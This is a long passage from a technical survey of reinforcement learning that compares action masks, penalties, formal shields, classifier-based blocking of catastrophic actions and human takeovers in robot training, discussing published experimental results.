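Removing an action saves the agent the time it would spend trying that action. It can also cut off every state reachable only through that action, which often saves far more time.

### Fewer states to learn about

The Taxi experiment by Abel and colleagues, which used a −0.01 block on wrong drop-offs, is a clear example of restricting actions. The taxi starts at (1,1) on a 10 × 10 grid and must take one passenger from (4,3) to (2,2). The researchers wrote the rule in advance, so no person supervised the training.

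Without the block, the agent can leave the passenger in any cell. The state consists of the taxi's cell and the passenger's location, which is either inside the taxi or one of the 99 cells other than the destination, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 states. With the block, the passenger is either still at (4,3) or in the taxi, which reduces the number of states by 98 per cent, to 200.

Abel and colleagues tested action pruning on a Q-learner that took a random action a fifth of the time and on R-MAX, which builds a model of the task by counting the outcomes of its actions. R-MAX used its model to plan four steps ahead. Both learners collected more total reward with pruning. R-MAX gained more than the Q-learner and effectively solved the task after a small number of episodes.

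The paper attributes the faster learning to the smaller number of reachable states, but doesn't explain why R-MAX benefited more. The likely reason is that R-MAX treats each action as earning the highest possible reward until it has tried that action often enough in a given state, so it seeks out untried actions. Without the block, every drop-off in a new cell makes another 100 states reachable, and R-MAX can spend a long time trying actions in them before it delivers a passenger. The Q-learner also enters such states, but doesn't explore them systematically.

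Even with the block, the agent has to attempt a wrong drop-off to learn that it achieves nothing, and it may have to do this in each of 99 cells. A mask would prevent these attempts. This matters little when only one action is forbidden, but in some tasks almost every action is invalid.

### A mask against a penalty in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources, and earned a reward of 1 each time a worker collected a load or brought one back to base. To give an order, the agent picks the cell of the unit that should act, a type of action, details such as the direction, and a cell to attack. On the largest map there are about three billion combinations. Usually only two of the agent's units, the base and one worker, can take orders. A randomly chosen cell contains one of them 12.5 per cent of the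 time on a 4 × 4 map, but only 0.35 per cent of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds for each. The masked agents could select only valid units to command and attack, but could still get other details of an order wrong. The penalised agents could choose any action, and each invalid one added 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 to their reward.

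This closely resembles a block with penalty, except that the game clock keeps running, so each invalid action also wastes one of the 200 steps in an episode. The study therefore also compares pruning inside the agent with pruning outside it. The table shows the average return at the end of training, using the best of the four penalties for each map. The last column gives the return of masked agents when Huang and Ontañón tested them without the mask.

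| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Masked agents reached 40 on every map. They needed 9 per cent of the training steps on the smallest map and 18 per cent on the largest, even though the largest has 36 times as many cells. Penalised agents reached 40 only on the smallest map, and only with a penalty of −0.01. On that map, penalties of 0 and −0.1 gave about 30, and a penalty of −1 gave nothing.

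The task has no negative rewards of its own, so all four penalty sizes meet the condition from the previous section, and harvesting is still the best policy. The penalised agents failed to learn this policy, even though they found rewards fairly early. On every map, they found their first reward within 3.5 per cent of training, compared with 0.1 per cent for masked agents.

Their later behaviour depended on the penalty. With a penalty of 0, agents on the largest map tried to command an invalid unit in about 198 of the 200 steps. With −0.01 or −0.1, they learned to avoid this almost completely, but still harvested hardly anything.

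Naive masking, the faulty version from the previous section, did surprisingly well, with an average return of at least 38.5 on every map. On the smallest map it reached 59.6, because the agent learned to cross the map for more resources. But on the largest map it took 49 per cent of training to reach a return of 40. Its policy also changed much more abruptly between updates, which Huang and Ontañón warn could hurt performance on harder tasks.

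### How avoiding an action in one place suppresses it in another

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify one reason agents learn badly without a mask, which they call valid action suppression. In their example, an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", which does nothing anywhere else in the corridor. As the agent learns to walk, each wasted attempt to descend makes that action less likely. If the policy were a table, this would affect only the states where the agent had tried it. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it.

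Their theorem covers softmax policies in which the logit of action a in state s is

z_a(s) = φ(s)·w_a

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, its features, and w_a is a list of weights for the action. In a neural network, the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Let s* be a state that the agent has not yet visited and where a is valid, such as the staircase. The action is invalid in all the states the agent has visited so far. The theorem has two conditions:

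1. In every visited state, a is worth less than the best valid action.
2. The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, so that φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0.

In the second condition, E is the average over visited states, and c(s) = π(a|s)|A(s,a)|. The advantage A(s,a) is the value of the action minus the average value of the policy's choices in that state, so c(s) is large when the agent often takes the action and the action is much worse than that average.

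With learning rate η, an average policy-gradient update changes w_a by −ηE[c(s)φ(s)]. This lowers the logit of a at s* by

κ = η φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)]

which is positive by the second condition. Let K_T be the sum of these reductions over T updates. If all n actions start out equally likely, then

π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

The n stays in the formula because the changes to the actions' logits add up to zero. The average logit at s* therefore stays the same, and the softmax denominator, the sum of the logits' exponentials, cannot fall below its starting value.

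For example, an agent with 43 actions initially has a 2.3 per cent chance of descending when it reaches the staircase. If K_T has grown to 5 by then, the chance is at most 0.016 per cent, or about one in 6,400.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as growing exponentially with training steps, but the theorem shows only that the limit falls exponentially with K_T. Each reduction is proportional to the action's current probability, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rarer. If the features and advantages stayed fixed, K_T would grow roughly as the logarithm of T, and the probability would fall roughly in proportion to 1/T. That is much slower than exponential decay but can still make a necessary action very rare.

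Engineers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Zabounidis and colleagues show that with a bonus of weight β and a maximum reward of r_max, the action's probability eventually cannot fall below exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))). With r_max = 1 and Huang and Ontañón's settings of β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this lower bound is e^(−10,000). That is too small to be a useful guarantee, though the real probability may be far higher.

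Suppression does not require a penalty, because the first condition holds whenever an invalid action wastes time that a valid action would have used well. A penalty makes the invalid action's advantage more negative, so it should speed up suppression. Faster suppression may be why the harshest penalty did worst on the smallest map in the strategy game. However, that experiment did not measure suppression, and Huang and Ontañón say only that the penalty seemed to discourage exploration.

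Zabounidis and colleagues measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through nine floors. Invalid actions have no effect and bring no penalty. Without a mask to block them, the probability of descending when this was possible fell from 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it was between about 50 and 100 per cent.

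The same thing happened in a chain of rooms from MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks. The agent lost 0.01 in reward for each invalid action that used no game time, much as in Taxi. Its probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 9 per cent to below 0.1 per cent.

With enough training, the unmasked agents mostly caught up with the masked ones. After a billion frames of Craftax, unmasked agents with the most complex network scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. With the simplest network, the scores were 26.9 and 30.4. In the MiniHack rooms, nearly all agents finished close to the maximum return of 1. But among agents whose network had a memory, masked agents reached that level after 16 per cent of the training frames and unmasked agents after 29 per cent.

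The main benefit of the mask in these tasks was therefore faster learning. The penalised agents in the strategy game trained for only 500,000 steps. Some might have recovered with many more steps, but that would be of little use where experience is hard to collect.

### When the mask is no longer available

In a simulator, a program can compute exactly which actions are valid, but a physical robot may have no such program. An adviser who trains an agent with a mask therefore needs to know how the agent will behave without it.

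Agents trained with a mask in the strategy game lost between 16 and 57 per cent of their return when Huang and Ontañón removed it. On the largest map, they tried to command an invalid unit in 150 of the 200 steps. They still did far better than the penalised agents on all but the smallest map.

The result was much worse in Craftax, where agents trained only with a mask fell to a return of −0.9. The game deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so this is the score for losing nine points and achieving nothing. In the MiniHack rooms, the return of agents trained this way dropped from 0.9 or more to between 0.1 and 0.3.

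According to Zabounidis and colleagues, masked agents fail because they never have to learn when an action is valid. Masking an action stops its logit from being updated, so nothing trains the network to distinguish a staircase from a corridor when predicting whether the action is valid. The network's features in states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or higher with its features in states where it was not.

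Their remedy is to give the network an extra output for each action and train that output to predict whether the action is valid in the current state, with the supplied mask as the correct answers. During training, the agent still uses the supplied mask to choose actions. Afterwards, the predictions can replace the mask, and the agent may choose any action whose estimated probability of being valid is above one half.

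If the network wrongly rules out an action that the agent would never choose, nothing changes, but if it rules out "descend" at the staircase, the agent is stuck. Training therefore weights each prediction error by how much it would change the policy. In Craftax, without the supplied mask, agents scored 43.2 with this weighting and 21.2 with a more standard method that treats all actions alike.

The agents that learned to predict validity scored 48.8 with the supplied mask and 43.2 without it, a drop of 11 per cent. The paper reports a drop of 2 per cent because it compares 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by agents that trained with no mask. If the mask will not be available after training, the benefit of using it is faster learning, since final performance is about the same as without it. The method also needs correct validity labels throughout training, so it does not help an adviser who cannot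 supply a mask.

### What an agent pays to discover a mask itself

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, calculate how much an agent loses if it has to find out for itself which actions are invalid. This gives a measure of what an adviser saves the agent by supplying the mask. In their model, an invalid action ends the episode, and each attempt reveals an exact score

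score(s,a) = φ(s,a)·u

An action is valid if its score is positive. The agent knows the features φ(s,a) of every action in every state, but not the d numbers in u.

Each attempt gives the agent one linear equation for these d unknowns. If a new action's features are a linear combination of those it has already tried, the agent can calculate the action's score in advance and avoid it if it is invalid. Every mistake therefore adds an independent equation, so an agent that does this makes at most d mistakes. If the features don't show how actions are related, d is the number of state-action pairs, which is 12 in the five-cell corridor. If 16 features describe 10,000 pairs, the agent makes at most 16 mistakes.

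With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and H steps per episode, one mistake costs at most H. Reboul and colleagues show that an algorithm which treats every action as valid until the evidence rules it out has a regret after T episodes of at most

H · min(T, d)

They also show that in some tasks, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

for some possible mask. Take episodes of 10 steps, 16 features and at least 16 episodes. The agent then loses at most 160, and in the hardest tasks no algorithm can guarantee a loss below 37.5. If the agent also has to learn the rewards and transitions, their analysis adds the cost of learning the mask to the cost of learning the rest, along with an allowance for chance that grows with √T. The two costs do not multiply.

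The loss from a mistake also depends on when the agent makes it. In one example from Reboul and colleagues, the agent starts in a room with many doors. One door leads to the best route, worth H. Some of the others lead to a safe route that ends with the same choice of doors, where a wrong choice still leaves a total of H − 2. With H = 100, testing a wrong door in the first room can lose 100, while testing it at the end of the safe route loses 2. The optimistic algorithm keeps testing doors in the first room because any untried door there might be worth 100. They therefore propose an algorithm that weighs the possible loss from each test against the chance of learning something new.

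An approximate mask helps too. In simulations with 10 states and 5 actions, the agent received the mask from an earlier task and a limit on how far the new mask could differ from it. Regret fell considerably when the two masks were close, but the benefit shrank as the possible difference grew. An adviser with an approximate mask should therefore also tell the agent how inaccurate it might be.

These results assume exact feedback and an agent that never repeats a mistake it could have foreseen. The PPO agents in the strategy game met neither assumption. Their only information about validity came through the reward, mixed with everything else, and those without a penalty repeated the same kind of mistake almost 200 times per episode. A mask can help such an agent much more than the bounds suggest.

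### Restrictions that rest on human judgement

A game's rules determine which actions are valid, but an adviser may also want to forbid valid actions that look unwise. Such restrictions can speed up learning a great deal, but they can also slow it down.

Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, used masks to give agents two kinds of human knowledge, rules of thumb and provably optimal actions. In one task, the agent had to reduce peaks in load by turning equipment off, which it could do only a limited number of times. Without a mask based on human knowledge, it never learned to manage the load effectively. Such a limit makes random exploration especially wasteful, because an agent that uses up its switch-offs early has none left when the peak arrives. The agents trained in a simulator,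 so the study does not show how much a mask would help an agent learning on real equipment.

Masks gave mixed results in a driving simulator. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a car with PPO to follow a route. In the unrestricted version, the agent chose among 11 steering positions between −0.5 and 0.5, and either used the throttle or did not, which made 22 actions. They compared this with three restrictions:

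- A mask allowed only steering positions within 0.2 of the current one, so the car could not swerve suddenly.
- A fixed set kept only the five positions from −0.2 to 0.2.
- In a relative scheme, the agent chose how far to change the steering, by up to 0.2 in either direction.

The table shows how many training steps each version needed to reach 60 per cent of the highest average reward that any version achieved. It also shows how often the trained car completed two kinds of test route.

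| Version | Steps to target (millions) | Success with one turn (%) | Success on straight roads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative steering | 1.02 | 70 | 100 |
| Five fixed positions | 1.41 | 50 | 75 |
| No restriction | 1.88 | 75 | 50 |
| Mask around current position | 2.75 | 25 | 100 |

The mask left the agent at most 10 of its 22 actions, but the agent needed 46 per cent more steps than with no restriction. Relative steering allowed almost the same wheel movements and was the fastest of all. This is probably because "a little further left" is one action under relative steering, whatever the wheel's current position. Under the mask, the agent has to learn a different action for the same movement at each position. Changing what the actions mean therefore seems to have helped more than removing some of them.

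The success rates are uncertain because each of the two columns covers only four routes. The car drove each route five times, but it always took its most probable action, so the repeated drives may have gone much the same way. The gap between 25 and 75 per cent may therefore reflect different results on just two routes. Delavari and colleagues also do not report repeated training runs, so the differences in learning speed could be partly due to chance.

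They also tried two stricter fixed sets with only three steering positions each, and both ended with lower rewards than the set of five. They suggest that agents using these sets had too little room to manoeuvre. More training can't fix this, because the agent can never discover that it needs a sharper turn.

### Masks stated in words

Language models normally write their actions as text, so an engineer can also state a mask in the prompt. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this while training models to play chess. The prompt gave the position, the legal moves and a list of allowed moves. If the model chose a move that wasn't on the allowed list, it received a fixed penalty and the attempt ended. The model could still write a forbidden move, so this method is closer to ending the episode after a forbidden action than to masking actions inside the policy.

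The purpose was to make the model try different moves. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight answers give the same move and get the same score, none beats the average and the model learns nothing about which move is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a program remove the moves the model had just tried and prompt it again, for up to four rounds. The program stopped early if the model found the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, rated best.

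This restriction differs from the others in this section because the program removed moves for being familiar, whether they were good or bad. It could never remove the best move, since finding that move ended the process. But the method required knowing the best move in advance, and an adviser who knows the best action in every training state is rare outside games like chess.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 chess puzzles. Both models solved more puzzles when trained with pruning than when trained with the same scores but no pruning. The smaller model with pruning also solved more than the larger one without it. In full games against a weak version of Stockfish, the models trained with pruning also made less serious mistakes.

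The prompts also differed, which makes it harder to credit the whole gain to pruning. The prompt used with pruning described the allowed moves as a shortlist of "often-promising" candidates and included an instruction to compare them. The prompt for the other models had no shortlist. A fairer test would give both groups the same instructions and change only whether the program removes moves between rounds.

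## Blocking dangerous actions while the agent is still learning

Masks and blocks can prevent harm as well as save the agent wasted attempts. A shaping reward can make catastrophes rare but cannot rule them out, because the penalty comes after the action. An agent that takes a catastrophic action once in 100,000 steps still causes about 100 catastrophes in 10 million steps. A block would stop those 100 attempts before they caused any harm.

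In the Catcher test, agents that had to learn the speed limit by breaking it had a total return about five times worse than agents that a program blocked from exceeding it. Abel and colleagues ran 16 trials of 400,000 actions each, using a policy-gradient algorithm called trust region policy optimisation. The blocked agents saw the game stand still whenever the program withheld a move, but this had no visible side effect on their learning.

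No person took part in this test. The program read the paddle's speed directly, so it could not miss a violation. Where a person has to judge the danger, Abel and colleagues suggest storing each blocked state and action in a table, so that the person can stop watching once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action. If the states are images, the agent rarely sees the same one twice, so a classifier has to learn from the person's decisions and apply them to new states.

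### Training a classifier to take over from a person

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three Atari games. Since losing a video game causes no real harm, they chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a catastrophic action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Move the paddle up instead |
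| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Make the same move without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Make the agent choose again |

For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The program stored every state and proposed action, along with whether the researcher had blocked it.

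The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network classifier on these records. The classifier takes the screen image and the proposed action, and outputs a score for how likely the person would be to block that action. The program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Letting a catastrophe through is far worse than blocking a harmless move, so the threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn the game. The classifier then replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The classifier stayed on throughout, in case the agent explored at random or forgot what it had learned.

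Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The first Road Runner classifier failed on unfamiliar states until the researchers corrected its training labels.

The Pong classifier, trained on data from one agent, also blocked every catastrophe by agents with different networks and a different learning algorithm, and by an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. An adviser who wants to try several learning algorithms may therefore need to supervise only one of them.

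### Why penalties alone did not stop the catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues compared this with a version in which a person still blocked catastrophes at the start, but afterwards the agent received a large negative reward for each catastrophe instead of being stopped. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest return the agents achieved in any episode, so an agent could never gain more from a catastrophe than it lost. In Space Invaders, the learning program reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which made such a large penalty impossible.

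These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they kept causing them in all three games. They also learned more slowly than the blocked agents and scored lower. The size of the penalty cannot explain this in Pong and Road Runner.

To find the cause, the researchers counted the catastrophes that a blocked agent still attempted after it had mastered Pong. One possible cause was that the agent drew its actions at random from its policy, so they made it always take its most probable action. The other was forgetting, in which updates to a neural network overwrite what it learned earlier, so they froze the network by setting the learning rate to zero. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

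| How the agent chose | Still learning | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not help while it was still learning. Freezing the network cut the attempts at catastrophic actions to a quarter with random choices and to zero without them, so forgetting was the main cause of the attempts. While learning continued, the network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

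An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops encountering it, so its recent experience no longer includes the penalty. The agent then forgets the danger and has to repeat the mistake to relearn it. A block prevents these repeated attempts from becoming catastrophes, though the agent is still penalised for them. The researchers traced forgetting only in Pong, so other causes may have contributed in the other two games.

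### How long a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs to supervise the agent as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time it takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 observations and 120 examples, for a total of 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

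The time was this short because a new agent often headed for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid it, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the agent had avoided the zone this reliably from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a classifier one very simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching without a break.

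Some dangers are also rare because the agent takes a long time to reach them. The game Montezuma's Revenge has many rooms with ledges the agent can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to see all of these rooms, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

Blocking can make examples scarce. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and didn't go near the other two for many episodes. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. An adviser can do the same in any task where it is safe and practical to place the agent near the danger.

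Even 120 examples give limited assurance. A classifier that misses one catastrophic action in 40 would still catch all 120 in a test about 5 per cent of the time. That many examples may be enough for a simple danger like the one in Pong, but varied dangers require many more.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the human labour by changing the agent. Their agent learned to predict the next state and reward, planned its moves from these predictions, and later switched to an ordinary policy-gradient method. They tested it on a small island where the catastrophe was stepping into the water. After 1,000 supervised steps, a classifier trained on the planning agent's moves matched the person's decisions 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for one trained on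 an ordinary agent's moves.

| Catastrophes during training | 4 × 4 grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with classifier | 54 | 157 |
| Planning agent | 49 | 100 |
| Planning agent with classifier | 7 | 22 |

Planning reduced catastrophes even without a classifier, and planning with a classifier worked best. But 22 catastrophes remained on the island, although the planning agent's classifier had caught every dangerous action in its test. The agent probably later reached situations that the test had not covered. Saunders and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the classifier has to judge states unlike its training examples.

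### Dangers that no one can stop at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could prevent just before they happened. In Pong, the paddle can turn back at the edge of the forbidden zone, so the person only has to notice when it gets close and does not need to be good at the game. If losing a point had been the catastrophe, the person would often have had to block a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing seemed wrong.

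A car has the same problem. Its braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop, but a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 metres. At 30 m/s, blocking the accelerator 50 metres from a wall is too late. The person has to intervene much earlier, and the classifier has to learn how the last safe moment depends on speed.

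The task must also give the person time to react. Researchers can slow down a video game but not a falling object. For fast tasks, or dangers that develop over many steps, a program has to work out in advance which actions are still safe.

### Shields calculated from a safety rule

A shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions, using a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.

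These figures determine the last safe moment to act. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres and nobody draws water, three seconds at full flow bring the level to 100, which breaks the rule. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Similarly, closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank before the agent is allowed to open it again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4. A person who intervened only when the tank was about to overflow would be too late, because the valve could not yet be closed.

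For more complicated rules, the program treats the problem as a game against the environment, which may respond to each action in any way the model allows. It discards every state that breaks the rule, then keeps discarding states from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding the discarded ones, until there are no more to discard. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent among them. It can mask out all other actions before the agent chooses, or let the agent choose and replace any unsafe action with a safe one.

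Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both results hold regardless of how the agent learns.

The model can be much simpler than the task. It needs no rewards or probabilities, and it can ignore anything irrelevant to safety, such as how the water level affects the heater's energy use. But it must include every safety-relevant event that can happen. If the tank's inlet can deliver 3 litres per second, a shield whose model assumes a maximum of 2 may allow an overflow. With a shield, people therefore don't have to watch the agent, but they do have to write a correct rule and model.

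Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write that shields remain rare in practice because they require expertise in formal modelling and the shielding tools did not fit common learning software. Their program, TempestPy, connects the tools to that software and automatically generates the models for a collection of small grid worlds. For other tasks, the adviser still has to write the model.

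When outcomes are random, every action may carry some risk. TempestPy therefore calculates each action's risk, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If none qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. A low threshold can still allow frequent accidents, because it applies to each decision separately. If an agent makes 20 choices in an episode, each with its own 5 per cent risk, it breaks the rule in 64 per cent of episodes.

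### Shields and learning speed

Shields also often speed up learning. In Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, shielded agents learned faster in a driving task, in small grids and in the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to learning. In one of the grids, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained an agent with larger penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield. It never reached the maximum reward, although both the shielded agent and an unshielded one with ordinary penalties did.

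*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studied shielding in six grid tasks where the agent could not see the whole situation. Building the shields required knowing which transitions were possible, but not how likely they were. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, the same random agent could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it soon had successful episodes to learn from.

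In another task, where the agent had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, the shield helped only slightly. It rarely ruled out an action, and many of the collisions it prevented were unlikely. Even with the shield, an agent acting at random reached the door in only 8 per cent of episodes, because blocking dangerous actions does not guide the agent to the goal.

Shaping can provide that direction, and Carr and colleagues tested it together with shielding. A shaping reward sped up early learning but sometimes lowered final performance, and it seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Adding a shield improved the results with or without the shaping reward.

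### Removing the shield

Agents that train behind a shield may depend on it, as masked agents did in the strategy game. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake, using a shield that calculates the risk of each turn while the snake is still travelling to the next crossing. One agent had an incentive to cut off its opponent, which meant taking risks. The table shows how many of 1,000 games this agent won after different kinds of training.

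| Training | Tested without shield | Tested with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The shielded agents did better during training, but without the shield they lost more games than the agent trained without one. Penalising blocked actions closed less than half of the gap. The study suggests that the penalties were harder to learn from than real crashes because they applied to moves that might lead to a crash several steps later.

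With the shield in place during the test, all three agents did about equally well. But adding a shield only after training can reduce performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents that trained with a shield and agents that received one afterwards, with training penalties of 0 to 1,000 for each violation. The agents that trained with a shield did better, because the others had learned strategies that the shield kept interrupting.

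Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. The table shows the number of violations over 5,000 episodes of training, averaged across the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
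| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield lets the agent experience a few penalties while it is still protected most of the time. This is suitable when the shield is overcautious and the harms it prevents are serious but tolerable, but not when the actions are catastrophic, because even one of the 27 violations would then be unacceptable.

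Even when the shield was switched off abruptly, these agents were still safer than agents that had never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. This is probably because the Snake agents could learn the game without help, whereas many of the unshielded agents in Carr and colleagues' tasks hardly ever reached the goal and learned poor policies.

### Human takeovers in robot learning

Engineers working with real robots often have no model from which to calculate a shield, so a person must again watch the robot learn. In many recent experiments, that person steers the robot by hand when it goes wrong. Taking over stops the robot's action, supplies a better one, and gives the robot an example to learn from.

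In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in this way, without a reward function. When the person took over, the program trained the value network to give the person's action a value of 1 and the robot's interrupted action a value of −1. Ordinary value updates then spread these values to other states. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time.

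The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using camera images. The table compares its success rate over 20 trials of each kind with that of a robot that only imitated a similar number of human demonstration steps.

| Test | Takeovers (%) | Imitation only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 100 | 25 |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 85 | 50 |
| Passing a walking person | 90 | 45 |
| Emergency stop | 100 | 60 |

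The human supervisor could prevent collisions during training, but the finished policy still collided or got stuck in one of every ten trials with a walking person. Seven minutes of takeovers can produce a useful policy, but not one that is safe to run unsupervised around people.

Robot arms that handle objects need longer training, although the person has less to do as the robot improves. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator took over when failure was close but still avoidable. The operator controlled 15 to 20 per cent of the steps early in training and 0 to 3 per cent near the end, but someone has to keep watching between interventions. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long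 such training can last. Their system, AutoSERL, uses a single recorded demonstration to guide the robot and help it recover from failures.

Other systems learn when and how to step in. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a program that detects when the robot is making no useful progress and steers it towards a state that previously led to success. In the paper's own tests, this reduced human interventions by 57 per cent compared with earlier methods. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), keeps learning during training. It chooses between letting the robot act, steering it back to a demonstrated path, and running a program written for the task, such as one that reopens the gripper and tries to grasp a ring again. It occasionally leaves the robot alone to check how much help it still needs.

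Lin and colleagues compared four systems on one robot arm across five tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. HIL-SERL, the oldest of the four systems, relies on a person for all corrections.

| System | Success after training (%) | Steps under human control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| AutoSERL | 73.7 | 14.3 |
| UniIntervene | 83.7 | 18.8 |
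| UniIntervene++ | 89.7 | 0.8 |

In the longest run, a person controlled the robot for only about 24 seconds out of 131 minutes. But automatic help controlled it for about 55 per cent of all steps, and some of the human work had shifted to writing the task programs. When Lin and colleagues removed these programs, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they checked.

The share of steps under human control is also a poor measure of how many accidents people prevent. In a study reported in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. Automatic help that gets a stalled robot moving again can therefore replace many takeovers without detecting any danger.

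Lin and colleagues kept a person ready to override the robot for safety throughout each run, which lasted between 29 and 131 minutes. Most of the remaining takeovers came early, when the robot was more likely to enter unsafe states. Such supervision was practical because the robots needed only 18,000 to 82,000 steps. At the same pace of about ten steps per second, the 100 million frames that Saunders and colleagues considered for Montezuma's Revenge would take nearly four months of continuous watching.

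## Guidance from real people and what their mistakes cost

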